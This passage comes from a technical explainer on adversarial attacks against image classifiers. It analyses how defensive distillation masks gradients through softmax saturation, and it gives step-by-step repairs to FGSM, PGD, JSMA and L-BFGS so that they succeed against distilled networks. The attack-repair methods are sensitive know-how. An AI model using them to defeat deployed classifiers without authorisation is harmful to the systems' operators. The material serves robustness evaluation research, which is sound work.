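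This affects the softmax because standard code subtracts the largest logit from all the others before exponentiating, to avoid numbers too large to store. The largest logit then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and all the others together contribute $e^{-m}$. Here $m$ is nearly the same as the logit margin. (Barron and colleagues subtract the log of the other classes' summed exponentials instead of the largest other logit, which with ten classes makes $m$ smaller by at most 2.2.)

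When $m$ exceeds 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 36.7 in 64-bit, the sum $1 + e^{-m}$ rounds to 1. The code then computes a probability of exactly 1 for the predicted class and a loss of exactly 0. Even for logits of 9, −9 and −9, the standard functions in JAX, a numerical computing library, return zero for both the loss on the predicted class and its derivative with respect to that class's logit. The derivatives with respect to the other logits stay nonzero until $m$ reaches about 88, because computing them doesn't involve adding a tiny number to 1.

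Barron and colleagues studied how this affects training, but attacks use the same code. Their analysis implies that an attack on the predicted class's loss gets an incomplete gradient when $m$ is between 16.6 and 88. Tripling the logits in the example makes the margin 18. The exact derivative of the loss with respect to the feature is then $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$, but standard 32-bit code drops the contribution from A's logit and returns $0.9 \times 10^{-6}$.

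The sign is still correct in this case, but it would be wrong for a feature that raises A's logit twice as fast as B's. Brightening that feature makes the network more certain of A, so an attacker should darken it. With A's contribution missing, the computed gradient includes only the rise in B's logit, so FGSM brightens the feature. A moderately saturated network can therefore cause an attack to change the input in the wrong direction before the gradient disappears.

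This can happen without distillation. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying a classifier's logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but can make the gradient of the loss exactly zero. They demonstrated the effect in reverse on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns the image to within a fixed distance of the original after each one.

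With the model's original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found few adversarial examples. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, the same attack on the same 1,000 test images found far more. The rescaling did not change the model's decisions, so only the scale of the logits can explain the difference.

### Which gradient, for which label

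Whether a distilled network's gradient is zero depends on which quantity the attacker differentiates, for which label, and at what numerical precision.

The softmax alone makes the gradient vanish. In the distilled version of the example, the derivatives of the logits are −4,000, 2,000 and 0. An attack that bypasses the softmax therefore avoids the problem, but it can still fail. Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA-Z, which takes its gradients from the logits, also failed on distilled networks because of how it weighs one logit against another.

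For the cross-entropy loss, the label makes the difference. The following is a derivation, not a measurement. The loss for a label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{loss}(x, y) = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and its derivative with respect to the logit of class $j$ is $p_j - \delta_{jy}$. Written for all classes at once, the gradient is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 for every other class.

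Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts. In a saturated network, the softmax output $p$ is almost exactly the one-hot vector $e_c$. An untargeted attack such as FGSM is designed to increase the loss for $c$, but the gradient of that loss with respect to the logits, $p - e_c$, is almost exactly zero.

A targeted attack minimises the loss for some other class $t$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_t$, which is almost exactly $e_c - e_t$, with an entry of 1 for the predicted class and −1 for the target. Backpropagating it to the pixels gives $\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_t$, the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so saturation does not weaken the targeted gradient. In the distilled example, the loss for B is about 600 and falls at a rate of 6,000 per unit of the feature.

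This holds only if the code computes the loss from the logits in one step, as the formula above does. Some code first computes and stores the probability of $t$, then takes its logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, the stored probability of B is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity and the chain rule gives zero divided by zero. If the code avoids this by replacing small probabilities with a fixed minimum, the derivative is zero because the minimum does not depend on the image. In 64-bit arithmetic, the probability is about $10^{-261}$, and even the two-step calculation gives the correct answer.

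For the distilled network at temperature 1, the example gives these derivatives with respect to the feature:

| What the attacker differentiates | Exact value | Value in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of B | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Probability of B | $1.6 \times 10^{-257}$ | 0 |
| Loss for A, the predicted class | $1.6 \times 10^{-257}$ | 0 |
| Loss for B, from the logits | −6,000 | −6,000 |
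| Loss for B, from a stored probability | −6,000 | undefined, or 0 with a fixed minimum |

The last two rows may explain a disagreement in the literature. Carlini and Wagner reported that L-BFGS and targeted FGSM failed on distilled networks because the gradients were almost always zero, although both attacks use the loss for a target class. In Katzir and Elovici's two-digit experiment, the targeted versions of FGSM and iterated FGSM succeeded, while the untargeted versions failed. Carlini and Wagner attributed their attacks' failure to the gradient of the probabilities, which suggests that their code took the logarithm of a stored probability.

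Katzir and Elovici derived the gradient $p_j - \delta_{jy}$ and showed that its entry for label $y$ tends to 0 when $y is the predicted class and to −1 when $y$ is any other class. From this they argued that defensive distillation protects completely against untargeted attacks but is inherently unsuitable for defending against targeted ones.

Their own two-class experiment is a good test of this claim, and they were surprised by how it came out. With only two classes, making the network abandon one class is the same as making it choose the other, so they had expected targeted and untargeted attacks to behave alike. In exact arithmetic, they would. When the classes are $c$ and $t$, the step that increases the loss for $c$ follows

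$$p_t\,(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_c)$$

and the step that decreases the loss for $t$ follows

$$p_c\,(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_c)$$

The two steps differ only in length, which FGSM discards, so both versions of the attack would produce the same image in exact arithmetic. In practice they produce different images because $p_c$ is nearly 1 and $p_t$ is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Distillation's apparent protection against untargeted attacks therefore comes from this rounding, and an untargeted attack can avoid it by using a different loss.

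*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, shows this with an untargeted PGD attack on a distilled MNIST network. The attack failed on all three test images with the library's default loss, but succeeded on all three when the loss was changed to the difference between logits. The number of steps and the limit on how much each image could change stayed the same. Three images are too few to estimate a success rate, but even one success refutes a claim of complete protection.

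Katzir and Elovici also argued that no defence can remove the targeted gradient without making the network unable to learn. Training needs a strong gradient whenever the network's prediction differs from the label, and a targeted attack creates this situation by supplying a false label. This explains why the targeted gradient survives distillation. It doesn't prove that every trainable network is open to attack, because a non-zero gradient shows the attacker which way to change the input but doesn't guarantee that the class boundary is close.

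JSMA seemed to be an exception to their rule because it is a targeted attack that distillation blocks. They attributed this to distillation removing the part of the attack that lowers the correct class's probability. A simpler explanation is that JSMA-F differentiates the softmax probabilities, not the loss, and the derivative of the target's own probability also vanishes. In the example, that derivative is $1.6 \times 10^{-257}$ for class B.

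The loss also behaves differently once an attack succeeds. When the image has crossed well into class $t$, the network is saturated towards $t$, so the gradient of the loss for the original class $c$ is large and the gradient for $t$ vanishes. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, therefore treats successful and unsuccessful attacks separately, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Yu identifies underflow and rounding as key sources of error in the gradient, and as one reason attacks based on cross-entropy often overestimate robustness.

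### The 2015 measurements again

In their original paper, Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the gradients available to an attacker for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images and was below $10^{-40}$ for only 8. After distillation at $T = 100$, it exceeded 0.001 for 172 images and was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908.

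They had set their software to 32-bit arithmetic so that it could use graphics processors. A value of $10^{-40}$ is below the smallest number that this format stores at full precision, so many of the 7,908 averages were probably exactly zero. If the mechanism Carlini and Wagner describe is right, the 7,908 images have logit margins above roughly 90, and the other 172 are close to a class boundary. Such a mixture is unsurprising given the large spread in logits that Carlini and Wagner measured, though they measured it on MNIST.

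Papernot and colleagues interpret the reduction in the gradient by factors of more than $10^{30}$ as a sign of smoothness, but the size of such a factor depends heavily on the limits of the arithmetic and the chosen ranges. In the worked example, the exact reduction is by a factor of about $10^{256}$, even though the boundary has not moved.

The gradients cannot have been this small everywhere. CIFAR-10 test images have 3,072 features, each between −2.22 and 2.62, so no two images are more than about 268 apart in Euclidean distance. If a cat and a truck are both classified correctly with near certainty, the probability of "cat" has to fall from about 1 to about 0 along the straight line between them. Its average slope on that line is therefore at least 1/268, or about 0.004. If the slope is nearly zero around both images, it has to be much steeper somewhere in between.

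The average confidence counts wrong predictions as zero, so it can't exceed the accuracy, and it equals the accuracy only if the network gives every correct prediction a probability of 1. At $T = 20$, the average confidence was 81.06% and the accuracy was 81.39%. Dividing the confidence by the accuracy shows that the network gave its correct predictions an average probability of 99.6%.

At $T = 1$, where the accuracy is known only to within 1.37 percentage points, the same calculation gives between 87% and 90%. A saturating softmax would produce the rise in confidence that the 2015 paper presented as a benefit. The rise doesn't show whether the extra confidence was justified, because the measure ignores the network's confidence on the images it misclassified, which were nearly one in five at $T = 20$.

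Saturation also suggests another reason why the attack's success rate levelled off at high temperatures. Once most of the gradients have underflowed to exactly zero, a higher training temperature cannot reduce them any further. This is simpler than the explanation Papernot and colleagues gave, that the probabilities were already almost flat, which fits a network whose logits stay fixed while the temperature rises. In a network trained at $T = 40$, the highest probability they reported, 0.11, would mean that the top logit was only about 4 above the others, assuming those were equal. That gap is far too small to produce gradients below $10^{-40}$, so they may have measured a network trained at a lower temperature and reheated afterwards.

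## Gradient masking and why it is not robustness

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For a given image $x$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of a change, it requires two things:

1. Some change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$ alters the predicted class.
2. An attack that follows the model's gradients does not find such a change, because the gradients are zero, wrong, or accurate only very close to $x$.

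A model is robust at $x$ if no small change to $x$ changes its prediction, regardless of its gradients. If such a change exists, the model is vulnerable, but an attack reveals this only if it finds the change. Whether it does depends on which gradient it computes. A distilled network has a zero gradient for the loss on its predicted class and a strong gradient for the loss on any other class, so it masks its gradients from attacks that use the first loss but not from attacks that use the second.

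The term "gradient masking" comes from research on black-box attacks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) at first treated defences as outside their scope and listed distillation among the techniques that could help against their attack. They changed their minds in the published version, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, where they explained that the attack evades such defences because a defence on the target network does not affect the substitute network that the attacker trains. They used "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients, and applied the term to distillation.

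In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel credited the term to that paper. They wrote that distillation destroys the gradients that FGSM and JSMA depend on "instead of reducing the model's error".

The black-box paper uses a nearest-neighbour classifier as its example of a model without useful gradients. This classifier gives a new image the class of the most similar training image. Its answer stays constant until a different training image becomes the most similar, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. In the early version, Papernot and colleagues attacked such a classifier on MNIST. They trained a substitute network, starting from 150 images labelled by the classifier, and crafted 1,000 adversarial examples on the substitute. The nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified 27.3% of them when the change per pixel was 0.25, and 56.7% when it was 0.5. The 27.3% result is stronger evidence of vulnerability,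 because a change of 0.5 is half the brightness range.

Masking can be deliberate or accidental, and the definition in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) includes both. Distillation is a mixed case. Papernot and colleagues deliberately shrank the gradients that attackers use, but they did so because they expected smaller gradients to make the network more robust, and they did not intend the masking that resulted.

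### Rescaling the logits leaves robustness unchanged

Take a trained network with fixed weights and compare its predictions at temperature 1 and at some other temperature $T > 0$. Dividing both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it, so for any image $x$ and any two classes $i$ and $j$,

$$Z(x)_i > Z(x)_j \iff \frac{Z(x)_i}{T} > \frac{Z(x)_j}{T}$$

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit has the highest probability at both temperatures. Switching between the two temperatures therefore doesn't change the network's predicted class for any image.

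An altered image $x + \delta$ is adversarial if its predicted class differs from that of $x$. Neither prediction depends on the temperature, so the network has the same adversarial examples at temperature 1 as at $T$. For each image, the smallest successful change $\Delta_{adv}$ is therefore the same at both temperatures, and so is the average $\rho_{adv}$ over all images. This holds for every distance measure and for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

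The gradients, however, can differ enormously. With two classes and a logit margin of $m$, the predicted class has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m/T})$, and the derivative of this probability with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{dp}{dm} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

For a margin of 75, the derivative is 0.0022 at $T = 100$ and $2.7 \times 10^{-33}$ at $T = 1$. Lowering the temperature of a single network from 100 to 1 thus shrinks its gradient by a factor of about $10^{30}$ without removing any adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues reported a reduction of this size in 2015.

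The proof also works for functions other than division. Applying the same strictly increasing function to all of an image's logits doesn't change the prediction, even if the function differs from image to image. A defence that only changes the logits in this way cannot make a network more robust.

Papernot and colleagues argued that the low sensitivity achieved in training would persist at temperature 1, because resetting the temperature does not change the ranking of the classes. But the same fact implies that the reset, which produces the tiny gradients, adds no robustness, so any real gain must come from training.

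The difference between gradient masking and robustness is easier to see without distillation. Suppose someone multiplies the weights and biases of an undefended MNIST network's logit layer by 100, with no further training. The logits would then be about as large as those Carlini and Wagner measured after distillation at $T = 100$. Every prediction would stay the same, so the network's accuracy and robustness would not change.

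Yet an evaluation like the 2015 one should show a large improvement. The softmax would saturate on most images, so JSMA-F would rarely reach its target, and it would alter more pixels before succeeding or giving up. The gradients would shrink by many orders of magnitude, and the average confidence would rise or stay near its maximum, without reducing accuracy. These are the main results Papernot and colleagues offered in favour of distillation. If a network that is no more robust than before can produce all of them, they are not evidence that a distilled network is more robust. Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment made the same change in reverse.

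### The argument of 2015, premise by premise

Four claims supported the conclusion that distillation makes a network robust:

1. Small gradients at the test images mean that the model is smooth.
2. A smooth model takes larger changes to fool.
3. The size of the changes that an attack needs is a measure of robustness.
4. The existing attacks are close to optimal against any model.

Papernot and colleagues inferred smoothness from the average size of the gradient at each CIFAR-10 test image. But showing that the output changes little near an image requires a limit on the slope throughout that neighbourhood. Distillation lowers the slope at the images but raises it at the class boundary. A step function is the extreme case, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump.

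Even a model that is smooth everywhere need not take larger changes to fool. At $T = 100$, the derivative of the two-class probability with respect to the margin never exceeds 0.0025, while at $T = 1$ it reaches 0.25. An undefended network that runs at $T = 100$ is therefore much smoother than the same network at $T = 1$, at every point, and has the same adversarial examples. What matters is how smooth the model is relative to its margin. If the logit margin at $x$ is $m(x)$, and it falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance anywhere nearby, then

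$$\Delta_{adv}(x) \geq \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 100, so the bound does not change. In the worked example, it is 6/60 for the ordinary network and 600/6,000 for the distilled one, which is 0.1 in both cases. A training method that reduced $L$ without reducing the margin would improve the bound, but measuring probability gradients at the test images can't show whether distillation does this.

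Papernot and colleagues estimated robustness from the number of features that JSMA changed, but a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work. Even if every attempt on MNIST had succeeded, the figures would show only that the true value was at most 1.55% of the features before distillation and at most 13.79% after it. The true value could still have fallen, for example from 1.5% to 0.5%. Comparing the two upper bounds is informative if the attack overshoots by a similar amount on both models, but masking makes the attack worse on the distilled model.

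The same limitation applies when researchers report accuracy under attack instead of distance. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) point out in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* that the share of images still classified correctly under an attack is only an upper bound on the share with no adversarial example in range.

The remaining claim is that the existing attacks are close to optimal against any model. If it were true, the upper bound would be tight and JSMA's count would measure robustness without any appeal to gradients or smoothness. The network with multiplied logits gives a reason to doubt it, since an attack that works on the original and fails on the copy can't be close to optimal on both. But this doesn't show how far JSMA was from optimal on the distilled networks of 2015. That has to be tested, and an attack that found much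 smaller changes on those networks would show that JSMA was far from optimal.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof compares one set of weights at two temperatures. But a distilled network also has different weights from an undefended one because it trained on soft labels, and this training could have moved the class boundary. The boundary did move a little, since the small loss of accuracy on MNIST at $T = 20$ means that at least 46 of the 10,000 test images changed from right to wrong. But any two training runs differ in this way, and we can't tell from the change in accuracy whether the boundary moved closer to the other images or further away.

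The label-smoothing test in the distillation paper is weak evidence that softer labels have an effect of their own. JSMA succeeded about ten percentage points less often on the smoothed network than on the undefended one. At temperature 1, a network that matched the smoothed targets of 0.9 and 0.01 would have its top logit only $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$ above the rest, a gap far too small for underflow. If Papernot and colleagues trained the smoothed network at that temperature, something other than underflow caused the difference in success rate. The decision boundary may have been further away, or JSMA may have chosen worse pixels when using the smoothed network's gradients.

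Papernot and colleagues themselves suggested that smoothing might stop a simple one-step attack such as FGSM but not a more powerful iterative one.

Soft labels could thus account for some of distillation's apparent success. Finding out how much requires measuring the distance to the decision boundary in both networks, using attacks unaffected by the scale of the logits.

### Flat models that are robust

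A zero gradient does not show that a defence is weak either. A classifier that gives the same output for every input has a zero gradient everywhere, but this is not masking because the classifier has no adversarial examples to hide.

A useful classifier can also be both flat and robust. Suppose the input is a single number, one class lies near 0.1 and the other near 0.9, and the classifier puts its boundary at 0.5. If its logits are large enough, the computed gradient is zero at every data point. The boundary is 0.4 away from both classes, which is the largest distance possible. If the boundary is instead at 0.15 and the logits are scaled up until the gradients are zero again, an attacker who computes gradients at the data points gets the same zeros, but a change of 0.05 is now enough to fool the classifier on inputs near 0.1.

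Failed attacks on real networks are ambiguous in the same way. In the black-box paper, Papernot and colleagues compared networks trained on adversarial examples. One network resisted both direct attacks and attacks transferred from a substitute, while another resisted direct attacks much better than transferred ones, which is a sign of masking.

### Gradients that are non-zero but misleading

A gradient can also be large and correct at the current image but still point an attack in the wrong direction. Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Many also contain max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest value in a small window. The gradient includes only the paths through the network that are active for the current image. When the attack alters the image, some of these paths change, and the gradient no longer describes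 how the network processes the altered image.

Lee and Chandrakasan counted these switches in a small CIFAR-10 network. An FGSM step of 8/255 per pixel, about 3% of the brightness range, switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. They then fixed the attack by computing the gradient with smooth approximations of both operations, without changing the network's predictions.

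The repair made the most difference for a large network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, the network's accuracy under FGSM fell from 49.74% to 39.69%, while its accuracy under PGD fell only from 4.06% to 3.79%. The original gradients therefore hindered an attack that takes one large step much more than one that takes many small steps. Anyone who tested the original network only with FGSM would have concluded that it classified about half the attacked images correctly, although PGD could reduce its accuracy to about 4%.

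A network that falls just outside the definition of gradient masking can also look more robust than it is if the attack is too short. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with weight decay that grew stronger during training. After five steps of PGD, it still classified 7.11% of the images correctly, compared with 0.12% for a network without weight decay. After 100 steps, its accuracy was below 0.1%. Its gradients did lead to adversarial examples, but PGD needed more steps to reach them.

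### Near-zero loss in ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan found that undefended networks can have the same problem as defensively distilled ones. Ordinary training rewards large logit margins, and without a penalty on large weights, the margins can grow until the loss is almost zero. In a small CIFAR-10 network without such a penalty, many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$.

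They repaired the attack by replacing the correct class in the loss with the second most likely class and moving the image towards that class. The loss for that class is large, so its gradient does not vanish, for the same reason that targeted gradients do not vanish under distillation. They ran the repaired attack on the images that the original attack had failed to change. To make the comparison fair, they gave the original PGD attack as many random starting points as the two attacks used together.

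The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly when each pixel could be changed by up to 4/255. BN is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of a large photograph collection.

| Dataset and network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, repaired | PGD | PGD, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 84.75 | 19.50 | 10.79 | 2.55 | 1.68 |
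| CIFAR-10, small with BN | 87.09 | 28.66 | 9.93 | 6.26 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.65 | 21.90 | 11.34 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SVHN, small with BN | 94.29 | 28.60 | 23.81 | 2.80 | 2.59 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 95.42 | 49.74 | 45.46 | 4.06 | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG | 50.32 | 11.32 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.10 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG with BN | 50.72 | 4.16 | 3.22 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 57.24 | 19.78 | 3.36 | 2.02 | 0.40 |

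The effect is much weaker than in a distilled network. Even without the repair, PGD reduced the accuracy of all these networks to below 8%, so nobody who used it would have thought them secure. The distortion matters more when researchers compare networks. Before the repair, batch normalisation appeared to make the small CIFAR-10 network more robust. Accuracy under FGSM was 28.66% with it and 19.50% without it, and accuracy under PGD was 6.26% with it and 2.55% without it. After the repair, the version with batch normalisation was less robust under both attacks. On TinyImageNet, the WideResNet appeared much more robust than the plain VGG network under FGSM before the repair, but much less robust after it.

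Lee and Chandrakasan tested the role of large weights by training the small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary weight decay. With weight decay, the repair lowered accuracy by 4.48 percentage points under FGSM (8.71 without it) and by 0.19 points under PGD (0.87 without it). The smaller drops fit the explanation, since weight decay limits the size of the logits, but the repair still lowered accuracy.

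### Accidental masking in private training

Masking can also be a side effect of training for a different goal, such as differential privacy, which is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in a dataset can influence the result of a computation. The usual algorithm for training a network under this limit caps the size of each example's gradient at $C$, the clip norm, and then adds random noise in proportion to $C$ and a noise level $\sigma$. These gradients are taken with respect to the weights, so the algorithm does not directly alter the input gradients that an attacker uses.

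Tursynbek and colleagues reported that some settings of $\sigma$ and $C$ seemed to improve robustness as well as privacy. Boenisch and colleagues re-examined this on MNIST, using two small network designs. In one design, with $C = 10$ and $\sigma$ at 2 or 3, the PGD results alone suggested robustness. The attack's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even though the attack could change every pixel by 0.3.

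They then ran the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, checking only that the predicted class stays wrong. They also ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that follows gradients of the logits, and recorded how large a change it needed to succeed on every image. The table gives the results for this design, with distances in $L_2$. The last three rows are networks whose settings Boenisch and colleagues chose in order to produce masking.

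| Training | Boundary attack success within distance 1 (%) | Within distance 2 (%) | Change needed by the Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1 | 83.2 | 1.20 |
| $\sigma = 2$, $C = 10$ | 98.3 | 100.0 | 0.29 |
| $\sigma = 3$, $C = 10$ | 93.6 | 100.0 | 0.50 |
| $\sigma = 2$, $C = 5$ | 95.3 | 99.7 | 1.34 |
| $\sigma = 2$, $C = 6$ | 80.7 | 95.2 | 1.64 |
| $\sigma = 2$, $C = 7$ | 82.7 | 99.8 | 1.82 |

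The two networks on which PGD had stalled were much easier to fool than the ordinary network. In the private networks, more of the gradients were zero, and the rest were unusually large. At the first fully connected layer, the gradients ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training. Boenisch and colleagues suggested that PGD failed because such gradients contain little usable information.

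In the three networks with deliberately chosen settings, most of the gradients were zero. The boundary attack fooled each of them within distance 1 on more than 80% of images, over four times the rate for the ordinary network. But the Carlini-Wagner attack needed larger changes than on the ordinary network, so on its own it would have made the three networks look more robust. It probably needed larger changes because it depends on gradients. It computes them from the logits, so softmax saturation can't fully explain this result, and an attacker who only bypassed the softmax would still have trouble.

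With the same noise levels and $C = 10$, PGD did not stall on the other design, which was modelled on LeNet, an early digit-recognition network. The attack's success rate reached 100% with enough steps. Boenisch and colleagues attributed the masking to an unfavourable combination of noise, clip norm and network architecture.

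## Attacking a distilled network step by step

Scaling up the logits stops attacks without moving the class boundary, but a distilled network also has different weights from an ordinary one, so measuring how close its adversarial examples are requires an attack that works on it. Building that attack requires knowing why the older ones fail. The older attacks estimate how the output responds to each input feature, choose which features to change, and then check whether the network predicts the target class. Each step can fail separately, and each failure needs its own fix.

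### Finding what failed

If the computed sensitivities are all zero, the estimate has failed, and a better rule for choosing features will not help. If they are non-zero but the attack leaves the image unchanged, or changes it without bringing the target's logit closer to the largest one, the problem is probably the choice of features. If the network predicted the target class at some point but the attack still reports a failure, the success check is wrong.

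An attacker has to check the sensitivities image by image, because an average can hide the zeros. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared four ways of training a network, including distillation at $T = 50$. In the distilled network, the gradient of the loss for the correct class vanished for most images, but the average gradient was the largest of the four because the gradients for some other images were enormous.

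Distillation does not interfere with the check, which only identifies the largest logit, but faulty software can. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that four widely used attack libraries returned the last image of a PGD run even if it was not adversarial, discarding any adversarial examples from earlier in the run. When they attacked a distilled network, they found no discarded adversarial examples, but the gradients were unusable.

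The table applies the diagnosis to the attacks that researchers have tried on distilled networks. It includes DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary.

| Attack | What it differentiates | What fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-F | Softmax probabilities | Sensitivity estimate (zeros) | Divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax |
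| JSMA-Z | Logits | Choice of features | Use softmax probabilities, with the logits divided by $T$ |
| L-BFGS | Loss for the target class | Sensitivity estimate (zeros) | Divide the logits by $T$, or minimise the logit margin |
| DeepFool | Softmax probabilities | Sensitivity estimate (zeros) | Differentiate the logits |
| FGSM and PGD, untargeted | Loss for the predicted class | Sensitivity estimate (zeros) | Use a difference between logits, or the loss for another class |
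| FGSM, targeted | Loss for the target class | Disputed | Compute the loss directly from the logits |

The repair for DeepFool is inferred from Carlini and Wagner's explanation of why the attack failed, since they did not report a repaired version. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes a different group of attacks, confirms their explanation for both DeepFool and FGSM. At $T = 100$ both attacks failed because every component of the softmax's gradient was zero.

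Pintor and colleagues showed on 100 test images that repairing the wrong part of an attack does not help it succeed. Under the original attack, the distilled network classified 95% of the images correctly. They then tried AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With the cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD did no better, leaving accuracy at 99%, because a zero gradient stays zero whatever the step size. With a loss built from differences between logits, it reduced accuracy to 0%. Keeping the original attack but taking its gradients from the logits reduced accuracy to 1%.

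These figures show that the original attack was broken, but they are weak evidence about how close the adversarial examples were to the original images. For MNIST networks, Pintor and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distilled network was one of these, as seems likely, the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier can assign that image to only one of the ten classes, so its accuracy under a perfect attack could not be much above 10%.

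### Why JSMA-Z fails with usable gradients

JSMA-Z bypasses the softmax, so its derivatives do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner traced its failure to how it chooses pixels. For a pair of pixels, let $\alpha$ be the rate at which brightening them raises the target's logit, and $\beta$ the rate at which it raises the sum of the other logits. JSMA-Z considers only pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, and picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$.

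However, $\beta$ gives every other class the same weight, even classes with no chance of becoming the prediction. Suppose the worked example has a fourth class, D, so that the ordinary network's logits are 6, 0, −1 and −20. As before, raising the feature by $h$ lowers A's logit by $40h$ and raises B's by $20h$, but now it also raises D's by $50h$.

A and B still tie at $h = 0.1$. D's logit is then −15 and its probability is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the feature is as useful as before for turning an A into a B. But $\beta$ is now $-40 + 0 + 50 = 10$. Because this is positive, JSMA-Z scores the feature zero and never changes it.

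JSMA-F would accept the feature on the ordinary network. The derivative of a probability is proportional to the probability itself, so the rise in D's logit has almost no effect. B's probability rises at a rate of 0.15 and D's at about $5 \times 10^{-10}$, while the combined probability of the classes other than B falls at a rate of 0.15.

JSMA-Z is also sensitive to changes in the logits that have no effect on the output. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the three-class example, the feature changes the logits at rates of −40, 20 and 0, so $\beta$ is −40 and JSMA-Z accepts the feature. If each rate were 25 higher, giving −15, 45 and 25, the probabilities would be the same as before at every value of the feature, but $\beta$ would be 10 and JSMA-Z would reject the feature.

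Carlini and Wagner noted that, perhaps surprisingly, JSMA-Z works even on ordinary networks. They argued that distillation magnifies the flaw by making the logits about $T$ times larger, but larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. If distillation multiplied every logit by exactly $T$, it would multiply $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by $T$ and every score by $T^2$. The ranking of the pairs would stay the same, so JSMA-Z would change the same pixels in the same order.

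Distillation must therefore also change the slopes of the logits relative to one another. The high training temperature is one possible cause. Ordinary training hardly adjusts the logit of a class whose probability is already near zero. At $T = 100$ every class has a noticeable probability, so training adjusts all the logits, and those of the improbable classes may end up responding more strongly to individual pixels. They would then contribute more to $\beta$.

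Unlike some other experimenters, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that JSMA could succeed against a distilled network. They used it on an MNIST network distilled at $T = 50$ to try to turn 0s and 1s into each of the other digits, and report that all the attempts they show changed the network's prediction. They don't specify whether they differentiated probabilities or logits. The attack was easier in their set-up because their distortion limit was 0.25, compared with about 0.14 in the 2015 tests, and because they trained these networks for only four passes through the data, which may have kept the logits small.

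### The repair of July 2016

The first attack that Carlini and Wagner published against distillation was a modified JSMA. They went back to differentiating probabilities, which gives improbable classes little weight, and prevented saturation by dividing the logits by the training temperature:

$$\hat F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

The attacker makes this change only in the copy of the network used to compute derivatives. The check still uses the defended network at temperature 1, which predicts the same classes as the copy.

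In the four-class example, distillation at $T = 100$ gives logits of 600, 0, −100 and −2,000. Dividing them by 100 restores the ordinary network's probabilities and derivatives. B's probability again changes with the feature at a rate of 0.15, and D's barely changes. The modified attack therefore avoids both the zeros of JSMA-F and the misplaced weights of JSMA-Z.

Carlini and Wagner also changed the selection rule from the product $-\alpha\beta$ to the difference $\alpha - \beta$, and computed both rates from $\hat F$ instead of the logits. They considered one pixel at a time instead of pairs, which made the search much faster.

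They report that the difference worked slightly better than the product. Algebraically, the choice should hardly matter. For probabilities, $\beta = -\alpha$, so the difference equals $2\alpha$ and the product equals $\alpha^2$. Since the product rule considers only positive $\alpha$, both rules pick the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Rounding may explain the small improvement, because squaring a tiny derivative brings it closer to underflow. The attack succeeded because of the division by $T$.

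On MNIST with $T = 100$, the modified attack reached its target in 96.4% of attempts, compared with 0.45% for JSMA-F in the 2015 evaluation. Under the same limit of 112 changed pixels, it changed an average of 36.4, or 4.6% of the image's 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner give 4.7% because they count 768 pixels. They report that the attack also worked at other training temperatures between 1 and 100.

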